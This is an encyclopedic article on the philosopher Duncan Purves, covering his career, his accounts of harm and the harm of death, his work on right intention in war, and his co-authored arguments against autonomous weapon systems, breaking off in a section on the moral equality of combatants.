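# Duncan Purves: career and work on harm, war and AI

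## Who is Duncan Purves, and what posts has Purves held?

Duncan Purves is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Florida. He writes on the ethics of artificial intelligence, on what it is to harm someone, and on just war theory, the moral principles governing when war is permissible and how combatants may fight it. His work on AI deals mainly with autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without a human making the decision, and predictive policing, which uses software to estimate from past data where crime is likely or which people are at highest risk of it.

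Purves's work matters to the ethics of AI because it goes beyond the complaint that machines make mistakes. He and his co-authors ask whether something would still be wrong with relying on an autonomous weapon that hit the wrong people less often than soldiers do, or on a crime forecast that carried no racial bias. They look for the answer more in moral theory than in engineering. The title of a talk Purves gave in 2019, "Predictive policing: unbiased and unfair?", illustrates this approach. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Duncan Purves*, a short biography online in April 2026, also emphasizes moral decision-making by AI systems.

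### Education and posts

Purves earned bachelor's degrees in philosophy and French at the University of Missouri in 2006 and a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2013. For five years of graduate school, starting in 2008, he was graduate coordinator of the Rocky Mountain Ethics Congress, a conference at Boulder where he later presented several of his papers on AI. In a curriculum vitae from about 2022, Purves also lists a research fellowship in 2010–11 under the philosopher Brian Talbot. Seven years later, the two published a chapter together on whether robots should sometimes do the wrong thing.

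After his doctorate, Purves held three short posts, according to a later version of his curriculum vitae. He was a lecturer at Colorado Boulder in 2013–14, a visiting assistant professor at the University of Wyoming in 2014–15, and a faculty fellow at New York University from 2015 to 2017. None of these jobs had much to do with AI, though he published on autonomous weapons throughout the fellowship. At Wyoming he taught natural resource ethics, philosophy of language and a graduate seminar on metaphysics for ethicists. New York University divided the fellowship between its Center for Bioethics and its Department of Environmental Studies. His teaching there covered bioethics, animals and the environment, and he supervised nine master's theses on subjects such as kidney donation, climate refugees and access to water.

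The University of Florida hired Purves as an assistant professor in 2017 and promoted him to associate professor with tenure on August 16, 2021. He taught mostly general moral philosophy in his first year, but from 2019 through 2024 he taught a course called "Ethics, Data, and Technology" every year. He has led the university's working group on AI ethics and policy since fall 2021, and he chaired the search for a senior professor in the philosophy of AI in 2023–24. Purves, who writes on police software, also joined the City of Gainesville's Police Advisory Council in 2021.

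In 2019 Purves organized a conference at Florida on the social impact of AI, with speakers from law, engineering, medicine and philosophy. John Palmer, the chair of the philosophy department, called it "a turning point for the department" and credited it with making the department known as a leader in AI ethics. His remarks appear in the University of Florida's *Duncan Purves, Ph.D*, a profile for a research award that Purves won in 2023. The profile is not neutral, since the university was celebrating its own prizewinner, and Palmer's remarks are better evidence of what the conference did for Florida than of Purves's standing in the field.

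### Present role

Purves's rank, associate professor, has not changed since 2021. The University of Florida listed it on the philosophy department's page in August 2026 (*Duncan Purves, Ph.D*) and in the university's directory of experts in September 2026 (*Duncan Purves*). Two other titles are harder to date.

One is the UF Research Foundation professorship, the award that prompted Palmer's remarks, which is a prize for recent research and not a separate job. According to the University of Florida's *UF Research Foundation names 2023 Professors* (2023), 34 faculty members received it that year, after nominations from department chairs and recommendations from deans. It lasts three years and provides a salary supplement of $5,000 a year and a single grant of $3,000. Purves's curriculum vitae lists the $18,000 total and dates the award from May 2023 to May 2026. The department's page still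 showed the title in August 2026, but it also listed as current a National Science Foundation grant that, by his own dates, ended in August 2023. Most likely, nobody had updated the biography and the professorship ended on schedule.

Purves's other title is Glenn and Deborah Renwick Fellow in AI and Ethics, a fellowship in Florida's Department of Computer Science and Engineering. The fellowship is missing from the curriculum vitae of about 2022 but appears in a version with entries up to August 2024, so Purves probably became a fellow between those dates. A version with entries up to November 2024 gives only the title of associate professor, but the University of Florida's *Renwick Program Sponsors AI Ethics Workshop* (2025) still called Purves a fellow of the program. Purves helped organize the workshop, which was held in November 2025 and dealt with human–AI interaction, with researchers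 from Berlin and Indiana. It is uncertain whether the fellowship continued into 2026.

The only newer appointment is an editorial one. Since October 2024 Purves has been an area editor of *Ergo*, an open-access philosophy journal.

### The co-authors

Purves's curriculum vitae lists eleven peer-reviewed publications on AI up to 2023. He wrote only one of them alone, "Fairness in algorithmic policing" (2022), although he is the sole author of his main papers on harm and death. The view of autonomous weapons attributed to Purves therefore belongs equally to his co-authors, three of whom appear repeatedly.

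Ryan Jenkins is the most frequent. He is a full professor of philosophy and associate chair of the department at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo, usually called Cal Poly, and he works on military ethics and emerging technology. The Cal Poly's *Ryan Jenkins* page gives his doctorate as Colorado Boulder, the department where Purves took his, and that is the likeliest place for the two to have met. They have shared seven papers over ten years:

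- "Autonomous machines, moral judgment, and acting for the right reasons" (2015), with Bradley Strawser
- "Right intention and the ends of war" (2016)
- "Robots and respect" (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow
- "A dilemma for moral deliberation in AI" (2016)
- "When robots should do the wrong thing" (2017), the chapter with Talbot, in a book that Jenkins co-edited
- "Autonomous weapons systems and the moral equality of combatants" (2020), with Michael Skerker
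- "A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management" (2025), with Alexander Einarsson, Simen Oestmo and Lester Wollman

Jenkins and Purves were also co-principal investigators on the National Science Foundation project on predictive policing. They have worked together on both of the technologies Purves has written most about, and Jenkins contributed to all of the papers on autonomous weapons.

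Bradley Strawser wrote only the 2015 paper with them, the first in the series. He is a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, a graduate school for military officers, and in October 2026 the school's *Department of Defense Analysis* page listed him as the department's chair. UConn Today reports that he served eight years on active duty in the Air Force, for a time as an anti-terrorism officer, and taught philosophy at the Air Force Academy. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Bradley J Strawser* profile, he taught at the University of Connecticut from 2008 to 2011, then spent a year as a research fellow at the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership in Annapolis, and began teaching in Monterey in 2012.

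It is less clear how Strawser came to join the other two. Jenkins seems to be the link, since he, Strawser and Mike Robillard edited a book on the ethics of killing in war, though it came out two years after the paper. Purves had contact with Strawser's institution by October 2015, when he gave a talk there on a new problem for moral reasoning in autonomous weapons, at a conference on the future of just war.

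Jeremy Davis joined the work later, after studying the ethics of war. He took his doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2019 with a dissertation on whether people may favor their own nation when they fight in a war. He taught at the United States Military Academy at West Point from 2018 to 2020, then moved to Florida as a postdoctoral associate. The University of Georgia announced his arrival as an assistant professor in 2022 in *Welcome Davis and Cahill*, and still had him on its philosophy faculty in September 2026.

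Davis almost certainly held the postdoctoral post funded by Purves's $125,000 grant from Florida's Consortium on Trust in Media and Technology. The grant was for a project on algorithmic policing and public trust in law enforcement, and ran from October 2020 to October 2022. Purves does not name the fellow in the curriculum vitae, but Davis describes a postdoctoral position at Florida in his author profile at The Conversation. He says the same consortium supported his research there on trust in algorithmic policing, alongside the National Science Foundation project. The funder and subject match, and the grant's dates fit the gap between West Point and Georgia.

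The collaboration produced three papers. Purves and Davis wrote "Public trust, institutional legitimacy, and the use of algorithms in criminal justice" (2022) and "Should algorithms that predict recidivism have access to race?" (2023), and they wrote "Five ethical challenges facing data-driven policing" (2022) with S. Sturm and J. Gilbert.

### How the interests followed one another

Purves's work on harm, war and machines overlapped in time. Harm came first, in a conference talk in March 2013 and a short paper in 2014, "A counterexample to two accounts of harm". The first paper on autonomous weapons appeared in 2015, before the three full-length journal articles on harm and death, which came out in 2016, 2017 and 2019. In 2016 Purves published on the harm of death, on right intention in war (the requirement that a war be fought for the right reasons) and, twice, on robots.

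Publication dates also lag behind the work, especially in philosophy, where a paper can take years to reach print. Purves's list of talks helps show when he was working on each subject. In October 2014 he gave one talk on what a successful account of the harm of death would have to do, and another on right intention and the ends of war. Both subjects reached print in 2016, a year after the first weapons paper. In August 2015 he gave a talk in Boulder on whether robots must be consequentialists, that is, whether they must judge acts by their results alone.

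Purves began working on policing after moving to Florida. Purves gave the first talk on it, "Predictive policing and the demands of justice", in May 2018 to philosophers and computer scientists at Cal Poly, Jenkins's university. The National Science Foundation grant began in September 2019. The first paper, a review of predictive policing from the perspective of fairness, came out in 2021, and four more on policing and criminal justice followed by 2023.

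Purves continued to work on weapons after he began working on policing. He compared autonomous weapons with autonomous vehicles in a talk in July 2019, published the paper with Skerker and Jenkins in 2020, and spoke on military AI at the United States Naval Academy in April 2022. He has also worked on subjects other than war and AI. He co-edited a book on the ethics of climate economics in 2016 and has written several papers on animals, including one with Nicolas Delon in 2018 on the suffering of animals in the wild.

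Purves's interest in trust grew out of the policing work with Davis, which examined trust in police and courts that use algorithms. Purves has since applied their account of institutional trust to AI more widely. In the 2024 abstract *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Schuyler Sturm and John Madock used it to ask what would make an AI system worthy of trust at all. Sturm and Madock were both at Florida. Purves presented the idea three times between August and November 2024, twice under that title and once as "An institutional account of trustworthy artificial intelligence".

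Purves also presented his policing research to the International Association of Chiefs of Police in May 2024, in a talk on using AI to reduce crime and mitigate bias. His debiasing paper with Jenkins appeared in *Criminal Justice Ethics* in 2025.

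## What has Purves argued about harm, death and the reasons for war?

Purves's work on harm builds on the counterfactual comparative account. On this view, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been if the event had not happened and everything else had stayed as similar as possible.

Suppose, for example, that a woman dies in a road accident at 40, after a life worth 10 units of well-being a year, or 400 in all. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure well-being so finely. If she would otherwise have lived to 80, with each extra year worth 8 units, her whole life would have been worth 720 units, so the accident harmed her by 320. If she would otherwise have had only two more years, both of severe illness and worth −20 units each, her whole life would have been worth 360, so on this account the accident left her 40 units better off.

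The account can explain how death harms people without requiring the dead to be in a bad state. *The Badness of Death* (Purves 2014), an introductory piece, presents Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it comes we no longer exist. Someone who breaks a leg is in pain afterwards, but after a death nobody is left to be badly off. This is a problem for anyone who defines harm as being worse off than before, or as being in a bad condition. Comparing two whole lives avoids the problem, since the woman's actual life contains less good than the longer one would have.

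### Harming and failing to benefit

Another problem for the counterfactual comparative account is usually illustrated with an example that Ben Bradley introduced in 2012. In Purves's version, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, takes a few swings to check them for defects, likes them better than his own and keeps them. If Batman had not swung them, Robin would have received them and been better off. The account therefore implies that Batman harmed Robin by swinging a golf club, when he seems only to have failed to benefit him.

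Swinging a club is an event, so one cannot answer this example by saying that not giving a present is not an event and therefore cannot be a harmful one.

Most people also think that harming someone is much worse than failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman has delivered the clubs to Robin's porch, and the Joker takes them before Robin opens the door. Robin ends up without clubs in both stories and may be equally badly off, yet only the Joker acted wrongly. The natural explanation is that only the Joker harmed Robin, but the counterfactual comparative account counts both acts as harms.

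Some of its defenders accept this result and say that failures to benefit are harms. In *Harming as making worse off*, Purves (2019) keeps the comparison but adds a second condition. On this account, an event harms a person only if they would have been better off without it and it makes them have the level of well-being they actually have. An event that merely allows them to be at that level is not a harm.

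Purves uses a bowling example to explain the difference between making something happen and allowing it. Your partner decides not to trip you on your approach, and you roll the ball and the pins fall. The pins would have stayed up if your partner had tripped you, but only you made them fall. To explain why, Purves adapts a theory by the philosopher Fiona Woollard. Very roughly, an event makes an outcome happen if an unbroken chain of substantial facts connects the two. Facts about what is the case, such as the ball's rolling down the lane, are substantial, while facts about what is not the case, such as your partner's not tripping you, usually are not.

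That alone does not separate Batman from the Joker, because in both stories Robin's loss consists in not having clubs. The difference is that Batman kept clubs that were still his, whereas the Joker took clubs that already belonged to Robin. In Woollard's theory, a person who removes something that protects or helps another may be doing harm or only allowing it, depending on whom the thing belongs to. Belonging in this sense does not require legal ownership, so a rented apartment belongs to the tenant.

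This also explains why killing is a harm and not just a failure to provide more life. A killer destroys the victim's body, which belongs to the victim and which the victim needs for any future well-being. But Purves admits in a note that suicide is a puzzle for this explanation. Someone who dies by suicide during a passing depression seems to suffer a harm, yet the body they destroyed was their own. He suggests that the body of someone so ill may not belong to them at the time, which looks like a repair made to save the theory, and he calls the suggestion controversial and perhaps incoherent.

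Purves also argues that rival accounts of harm can separate harming from failing to benefit only if they also rely on the distinction between making and allowing. If so, relying on it is not a special weakness of the counterfactual comparative account. But anyone who thinks harming is worse than failing to benefit must then hold that the distinction is real and that it matters morally. Many philosophers deny that it matters. James Rachels compared a man who drowns a child in a bathtub with one who watches a child drown when he could easily help, and judged them equally bad. Purves wrote about those cases as early as 2011.

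Critics replied to the 2019 paper in the same journal, *Philosophical Studies*, with another golf example. Batman has two sets of clubs, one very good and one even better. He gives Robin the very good set, and if he had not, he would have given him the better one. Robin's well-being is 100 with no clubs, 110 with the very good set and 112 with the better one. Batman's gift makes Robin's level 110, and without it the level would have been 112. Both of Purves's conditions hold, so on his account the generous gift is a harm, whereas keeping both sets and leaving Robin at 100 would only have been a failure to benefit him.

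In their second case, Batman wins Robin $100,000 by hitting a dartboard. A thin ring around the board pays $101,000, but Batman is not accurate enough to hit it on purpose. His only other choice is to throw wide and win nothing. If he had missed the board, though, he would have hit the ring by accident. Purves's account therefore implies that Batman harmed Robin, even though hitting the board was the best thing Batman could do for him.

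These are strong objections, because Purves revised the counterfactual comparative account to fit ordinary judgments about harm. But they depend on the comparison he kept, not on the distinction he added between making and allowing, and the original account has the same wrong implications. That distinction might still be useful in a theory with a better comparison.

Philosophers are still looking for one. Klocksiem defended the account against the example of Robin's clubs in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), and *Doing Harm* (2023) disputed that defense. A more recent proposal, *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, drops the assumption that one criterion fits every act and gives priority to the alternatives relevant in the situation. Purves's account leaves another well-known problem unsolved. If a second car would have killed the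 woman a minute after the first, the first accident deprived her of only a minute of life, so the account implies that it barely harmed her. Purves acknowledges this and suggests combining his account with a solution by Neil Feit.

### When death is bad for the person who dies

Even if death harms people by depriving them of a longer life, it is hard to say when it harms them. The woman in the road accident had not yet been deprived of anything at 39, and at 41 she did not exist. One answer is that the harm occurs at no time, but most harms occur at some time, and an exception for death would make it look like a special kind of harm.

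Purves (2016), in *Accounting for the Harm of Death*, rejects that exception. He argues that death harms people in the same way as any other harmful event, and that its harmfulness has a time. He also wants to avoid the view that people have a level of welfare, even zero, at times when they do not exist. According to Ekendahl (2017), in *Death and Other Untimely Events*, Purves compares the value of whole lives and places the harmfulness of death at times after it. Ekendahl argues that this does not work. The difficulty is that if the woman has no welfare at 41, it is odd to say that her death is bad for her then.

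In *Desire satisfaction, death, and time* (2017), Purves gives a different answer, which he calls fusionism. He argues that some events harm or benefit a person only at a fusion of moments, meaning several separate moments taken together as one time. Death is then bad for the woman at a fusion that includes both a time when she exists and the time of her death, so no single moment has to contain both her and the harm.

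He uses the same idea to solve a problem about desires. On one popular theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. But some of the things people want happen after they have died or stopped caring. Suppose a novelist wants readers to enjoy her book a century from now, and they do. She doesn't seem to benefit while she is writing, since nobody has read the book yet, or a century later, when she is dead. Purves answers that she benefits at the time made up of both periods.

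Purves argues that a time with a gap in it is less strange than it sounds, because many events take place at such times. Choo, who discusses the view in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025), gives the example of a class that meets only on Mondays and Fridays. The example shows that one event can be spread over separate days, but it is less clear that it helps with harm. Part of the class takes place on Monday, whereas on Purves's view the woman is not harmed, even partly, at either of the moments that make up the fusion. Choo prefers a different view of when satisfied desires benefit people. He also notes that the philosopher Jens Johansson defends fusions for the case of death, on the assumption that its badness must have a time.

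The University of Florida lists the treatment of other animals, along with AI, among Purves's main interests. In "Meaning in the lives of humans and other animals" (2018), he and Nicolas Delon argue that a life has meaning when an individual intentionally does things that contribute to something valuable, and that many animals can do this. In "Wild animal suffering is intractable" (2018), they accept that people have a reason to prevent this suffering. They call it intractable because ecosystems are so complex that nobody can yet predict whether a large intervention, such as editing the genes of a wild species, would reduce suffering or increase it.

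### The reasons for going to war

The account of harm explains what a killing takes from its victim, but not when a killing is justified. Just war theory addresses that question for war. Writers have asked when a war is just since at least Cicero, and Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* revived the subject in 1977, after the Vietnam War (Jenkins 2014, *Just War Theory*). In the traditional theory, a state may go to war only if, among other requirements, it has a just cause, such as defense against an attack, and a reasonable chance of success. The war must also be proportionate, meaning that its harm must not be excessive compared with the good it achieves.

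Another requirement is right intention, or going to war for the right reasons. A government might invade a neighboring country and stop a massacre there, but only because it wants the country's oil. It has a just cause, and the war may go as well as a war can, but many people still feel that something is wrong with the war. In "Right intention and the ends of war" (2016), Purves and Jenkins ask what the requirement demands and find a problem with each reading they consider.

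On one reading, a war is just only if the state plans to achieve its just cause while keeping to the rules of just war. Purves and Jenkins argue that this condition adds nothing to the requirement of a reasonable chance of success. A government that has no plan to stop the massacre, or plans to abandon the effort once it holds the oil fields, is already unlikely to succeed.

On another reading, the motives that explain why the state went to war must be of the right kind. This adds a real requirement, because two governments could fight the same war with the same plans and only one of them would be justified. It makes war considerably harder to justify, but Purves and Jenkins argue that it may lead to an infinite regress. The regress probably arises because the right motive seems to be the desire to fight a just war. If a war is just only when the state has the right motive, the government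 must want to fight a war from the right motive, which is itself the desire to fight such a war, and so on. Any description of what the government must want therefore has to mention the requirement again.

On the last reading, from Uwe Steinhoff, right intention requires those who start a war to know that it meets the other requirements. Purves and Jenkins answer that the requirements of success and proportionality already cover this. Steinhoff (2018), in *Right Intention*, replies that those two cannot properly guide action by themselves. The disagreement seems to depend on what a chance of success is. If it depends on the evidence a government has, an attack based on a lucky guess already fails the test, and Purves and Jenkins are right. But if only the facts matter, the same attack passes, and Steinhoff has found something that the other requirements don't cover.

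Purves and Jenkins conclude that the right intention condition has no plausible reading left unless someone can stop the regress, and that this is a reason to drop it from the requirements for going to war. Janzen (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *A Critique of the Right Intention Condition as an Element of Jus ad Bellum*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics*.

The conclusion is in tension with what Purves and Jenkins had argued a year earlier, in their paper with Strawser on autonomous weapons. There they claimed that decisions in war, including the decision to start one, must be made for the right reasons, however much good those decisions do. Perhaps reasons matter in some way that no workable requirement captures. But the regress is a problem for the motive reading, the one closest to their earlier argument.

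*Deploying Racist Soldiers* takes the doubt further and also rejects the earlier argument, claiming that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser confuse what makes a person good with what makes an act good. On this view, a soldier who kills a legitimate target out of racial hatred is a worse person than one who kills the same target to protect civilians, but the killing is no less justified. Reasons matter only because they affect how people act, and the hateful soldier is more likely to later kill someone he should not.

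Ignoring the agent's state of mind altogether, however, removes the way many people distinguish terrorism from just war: terrorists aim at innocent people, while soldiers in a just war kill them only as an unavoidable side effect of attacking military targets. As *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) points out, those who think that intention never affects whether an act is permissible must find another way to draw the distinction, become pacifists, or accept terrorism. Intention is not the same as motive, though. The hateful soldier and the protective one both aim at the same enemy fighter, so one could hold that it matters whom a soldier means to kill but not why. The harder question is whether a killing with the right target and no avoidable deaths could still be wrong because of the reason for it, or because there was no reason.

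## Why do Purves and colleagues object to machines that kill?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that a killing can be wrong because the killer had no moral reason for it, even if the target was legitimate and nobody else died. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapon systems that would still hold however much the technology improved. The objection that a robot can't tell a soldier from a farmer, for example, would no longer apply once the robot could. They also hoped their objection would not apply to driverless cars, since many people who are repelled by armed robots look forward to self-driving cars.

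The best-known objection at the time concerned responsibility. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a village of civilians. The programmers could not predict what a learning system would do, the commander knew even less about it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because no one can fairly be held responsible for what the machine did. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argued in 2007 that such gaps make the weapons impermissible.

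Purves and colleagues reply that if a weapon never made a mistake, it would hardly matter that nobody could be blamed for one. But Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, summarize Sparrow as requiring someone to be responsible for every enemy death, including the lawful ones. On that reading, even a perfect weapon would cause deaths for which nobody is responsible. Real weapons will also make mistakes, as The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also reject Sparrow's conclusion, because they think the crucial question is how fairly the weapons distribute the risks of war, rather than who is responsible.

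### Moral judgment

Purves and colleagues first object that machines cannot make the judgments war requires, such as whether destroying a bridge is worth the lives of the people living beside it. Because a machine follows instructions, they assume it could judge such cases only if its designers could write morality down as rules that need no judgment to apply. They deny that anyone could do this, a claim known as the anti-codifiability thesis.

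Suppose a programmer tells a robot never to fire at someone who has dropped their rifle. The rule protects a surrendering soldier, but also one who has dropped a rifle to reach for a detonator. If the programmer adds an exception for detonators, the robot may shoot a prisoner who picks one up to hand it over. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that every moral code has this problem, because however subtle its rules are, a case will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong.

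Even philosophers who believe in general moral principles accept much of this. John Stuart Mill, who based morality on the promotion of happiness, wrote that no one can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. Purves and colleagues also claim that a machine could never have the judgment people need to apply rules. For this further claim, they rely partly on Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research who argued that formal rules cannot reproduce the intuitive knowledge behind human decisions. They leave open whether judgment requires consciousness, practical wisdom or something else, but they think computers lack whatever it requires.

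A machine without moral judgment might still kill fewer of the wrong people than a soldier would. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake: empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun; practical mistakes, such as firing a moment too late; and genuine moral mistakes, in which someone knows all the facts but weighs them wrongly. They accept that machines could make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers do. John Danaher, in *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), compares a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has none but does so only 5% of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier, especially since real soldiers also make moral mistakes.

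Programmers can also write down some of the limits. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes a design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin in which operators would upload the coordinates of hospitals and schools, and the weapon would never fire there. Such a list wouldn't settle whether to destroy the bridge, but it might prevent some of the worst mistakes.

### Killing without a reason

The second objection applies even to a weapon that makes no mistakes and fires exactly when an ideal soldier would. Purves and colleagues argue that there would still be something wrong with using it, because people must decide matters of life and death for the right reasons, and a machine cannot act for reasons. On one leading theory, acting for a reason means acting from a belief and a desire. On another, it means taking some fact to count in favor of the act. Purves and colleagues think a machine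 can do neither.

They defend the requirement with two invented soldiers, both fighting for a country defending itself from invasion. One is a racist who joined the army to kill members of the invaders' ethnic group, which he hates. The other is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in harming people but doesn't see harm as a reason against doing anything. He may have enlisted because he loves following orders. Both kill only legitimate targets and cause no excessive harm. Purves and colleagues expect readers to find it troubling to send either man to war. The machine is more like the sociopath than the racist, because it has no reason for killing, not even a bad one.

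Armies already contain some sociopaths, whom recruiters cannot always detect. Purves and colleagues answer that foreseeing that a few will get in is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. An army that bought autonomous weapons would be adopting such a policy.

These cases are less decisive than they look. The sociopath is stipulated to follow the rules, but a reader may still suspect that he would break them if his orders changed or nobody was watching. If this worry about his future conduct, like the one in *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, explains the unease, the case gives little reason to object to a weapon that has proved reliable.

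### Cars, landmines and the strength of the objection

A driverless car may also have to choose whom to hit, but Purves and colleagues think their objection largely doesn't apply to cars, because cars have a peaceful purpose and deciding whom to kill isn't part of their normal work. Cars would also have to make such decisions only rarely, whereas a weapon would make them all the time.

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, finds neither reason persuasive. He argues that combatants are legitimate targets, so a comparison should count only accidental killings of civilians, and by that count weapons and cars differ much less. But this assumes that killing a legitimate target without a reason is not wrong, which Purves and colleagues dispute. His better argument is that soldiers act on orders, so perhaps it is enough that the commander gives the orders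 with the right intention. Purves and colleagues reply that we still care about the intentions of a police officer on duty. That is true of an officer, who has intentions, but it doesn't settle whether a commander's reasons are enough when a machine carries out the order.

Purves and colleagues don't insist on the distinction. They say they would accept a high bar for any AI that makes life-and-death decisions, and add, "It is plausible that no autonomous system could meet this bar."

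Purves and colleagues don't call for an absolute ban. They claim that there is a strong pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons, one that always counts but that other considerations can outweigh. For example, an ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, while an autonomous mine might spare civilians. The autonomous mine faces an extra objection because it chooses whom to kill and does so without the right reasons. But sparing civilians is a moral improvement, and they say that one must weigh the two. They allow that autonomous weapons might be permissible if the weapons did significantly better than soldiers.

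This makes the view more plausible but less useful to campaigners. Armies would most want to defend the weapons that hit the wrong people less often, and the benefits of those weapons are also the most likely to outweigh the objection.

### No wrong reasons either

In 2020 Purves and Jenkins, writing with Michael Skerker, conceded that their second objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. An army of machines would not kill out of racism or revenge. They accept that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern with motives would favor replacing them with machines.

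In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reasons are morally preferable to regular troops, who are likely to act for the right reasons but may not. Young argues that only ideal soldiers would be better than such weapons.

That conclusion depends on how bad wrong reasons are. If nine soldiers in ten kill for good reasons and one kills out of hatred, killing without a reason is neutral, and good and bad reasons have equal weight, then the soldiers do much better overall than the machines. For the machines to do better, a bad reason must weigh more than nine times as much as a good one, or good reasons must count for nothing. Purves and colleagues would also deny that killing without a reason is neutral. Young's argument is strong against anyone who cares only about avoiding evil motives, but weaker against someone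 who thinks the dead were owed a reason.

James Simpson, also at the University of Florida, calls the argument unsound in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024). Simpson presents it as an "in principle" argument that deploying the weapons is morally impermissible, even if they decide as well as humans do. If "impermissible" means wrong whatever the benefits, that overstates what Purves and colleagues claim. Michael Robillard, who also rejects the argument, describes its conclusion more accurately in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* as pro tanto impermissibility, which large enough benefits could outweigh. Showing that killing in war doesn't require the right reasons would defeat both versions, but an example in which the weapons save enough lives to justify their use would defeat only the stronger version.

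### What machine learning changes

Purves and colleagues had narrow machines in mind. In a note, they say that the weapons they discuss could not play chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, diagnose an illness from its symptoms or pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Today's general models can do all of these things. Weapons have also moved closer to full autonomy. In 2015 Purves and colleagues counted no weapon in use as fully autonomous, but Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* cites a report by Manson that the United States has a drone able to pick out a moving target at sea and fire at it.

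This weakens the assumption that a machine can make moral judgments only if someone writes the rules down. It doesn't refute an argument about narrow weapons, which armies may go on preferring. Danaher objected in 2015 that a machine could infer its own principles from many sample cases. Researchers later tried this with Delphi, a language model that learned from examples of moral judgments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that Delphi had no agency, and that its makers had wrongly presumed that pairs of texts and judgments were enough for ethics. Models have since become much more capable. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar write in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that the best can "reflect capably (and voluminously) on moral questions" and act on their reflections without continuous human guidance.

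If a trained network counts as a set of rules because it is a program, then a network that judged hard cases as well as a wise person would show that rules can capture morality, though not rules that anyone could read. Whether or not it counts as rules, we can no longer conclude from the first objection that a machine must judge badly. The objection's remaining claim is that good verdicts are moral judgments only if a mind makes them.

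Purves and Jenkins had moved in this direction by 2016. In a note to *Robots and Respect*, their reply to Sparrow that year, they wrote that advances in machine learning had "rendered moot these concerns about machine 'understanding.'" Their examples were AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and Watson, which won at *Jeopardy!*. They said such machines could outperform people whether or not the machines understood what they were doing. This gives up much of the first objection but not the second, since a machine could outperform every soldier and still have no reasons for what it did.

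The second objection depends on what mental states a machine can have, which better performance doesn't settle. Skerker and colleagues say that acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar dispute a closely related claim, arguing that a system with no feelings could in principle have a sense of justice. For the philosopher John Rawls, this includes being able to act from principles of justice and not merely in line with them. They don't think that current systems have this capacity. So there is still support for the claim that today's machines cannot act for moral reasons, but much less for the claim that no machine ever could.

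In "A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI" (2016), Jenkins and Purves argue that it will be hard to make AI reliably moral whether or not it is conscious. An AI without consciousness may lack capacities such as empathy, while a conscious one may have a moral standing of its own that makes it wrong to use it as a servant. In "When robots should do the wrong thing" (2017), Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that robots are not moral agents, so moral prohibitions don't apply to them and they should simply produce the best results. They add that it can still be wrong for people to build such robots.

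### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow offered a new objection based on an essay by Thomas Nagel about the limits of war. Nagel held that anything we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at them as a subject. A soldier who shoots an enemy fighter responds to the fact that this person is fighting. Sparrow argued that when a robot picks the target, in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

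The strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a commander's means of killing, Sparrow says the disrespect depends on a society's conventions about what it means to send a robot to kill someone. In *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), he accepts that such meanings can change and that people may one day see nothing disrespectful in using robots this way.

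Jenkins and Purves replied that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory". A crew that fires a missile from far away may not know exactly who will die either, and has no personal relationship with the victims. They also argued that respect can be a reason to use autonomous weapons. If sending soldiers would be permissible, and sending autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect.

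In a rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow defended the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. Using such a weapon, he wrote, "will be a moral tragedy even if it saves lives." In the interview he gives the example of firebombing a kindergarten to make the enemy surrender, which would be wrong even if it shortened the war. The example shows that good results don't justify everything, but not that autonomous weapons belong in the same category, because the children are not legitimate targets and the weapon's targets may be. Purves and his co-authors later added that poison gas and napalm are cruel to the people they hit, while an autonomous weapon need not be.

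### Permission to kill

In 2020, four years after calling the distinction illusory, Purves and Jenkins defended one with Skerker. Their argument starts from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally permitted to kill and equally liable to be killed. Many philosophers reject this doctrine because they think soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have no right to kill those defending themselves. Skerker and colleagues don't try to convince these philosophers. They mainly want to explain why the thought of a robot killing people horrifies so many, although one of the three admits to finding it no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

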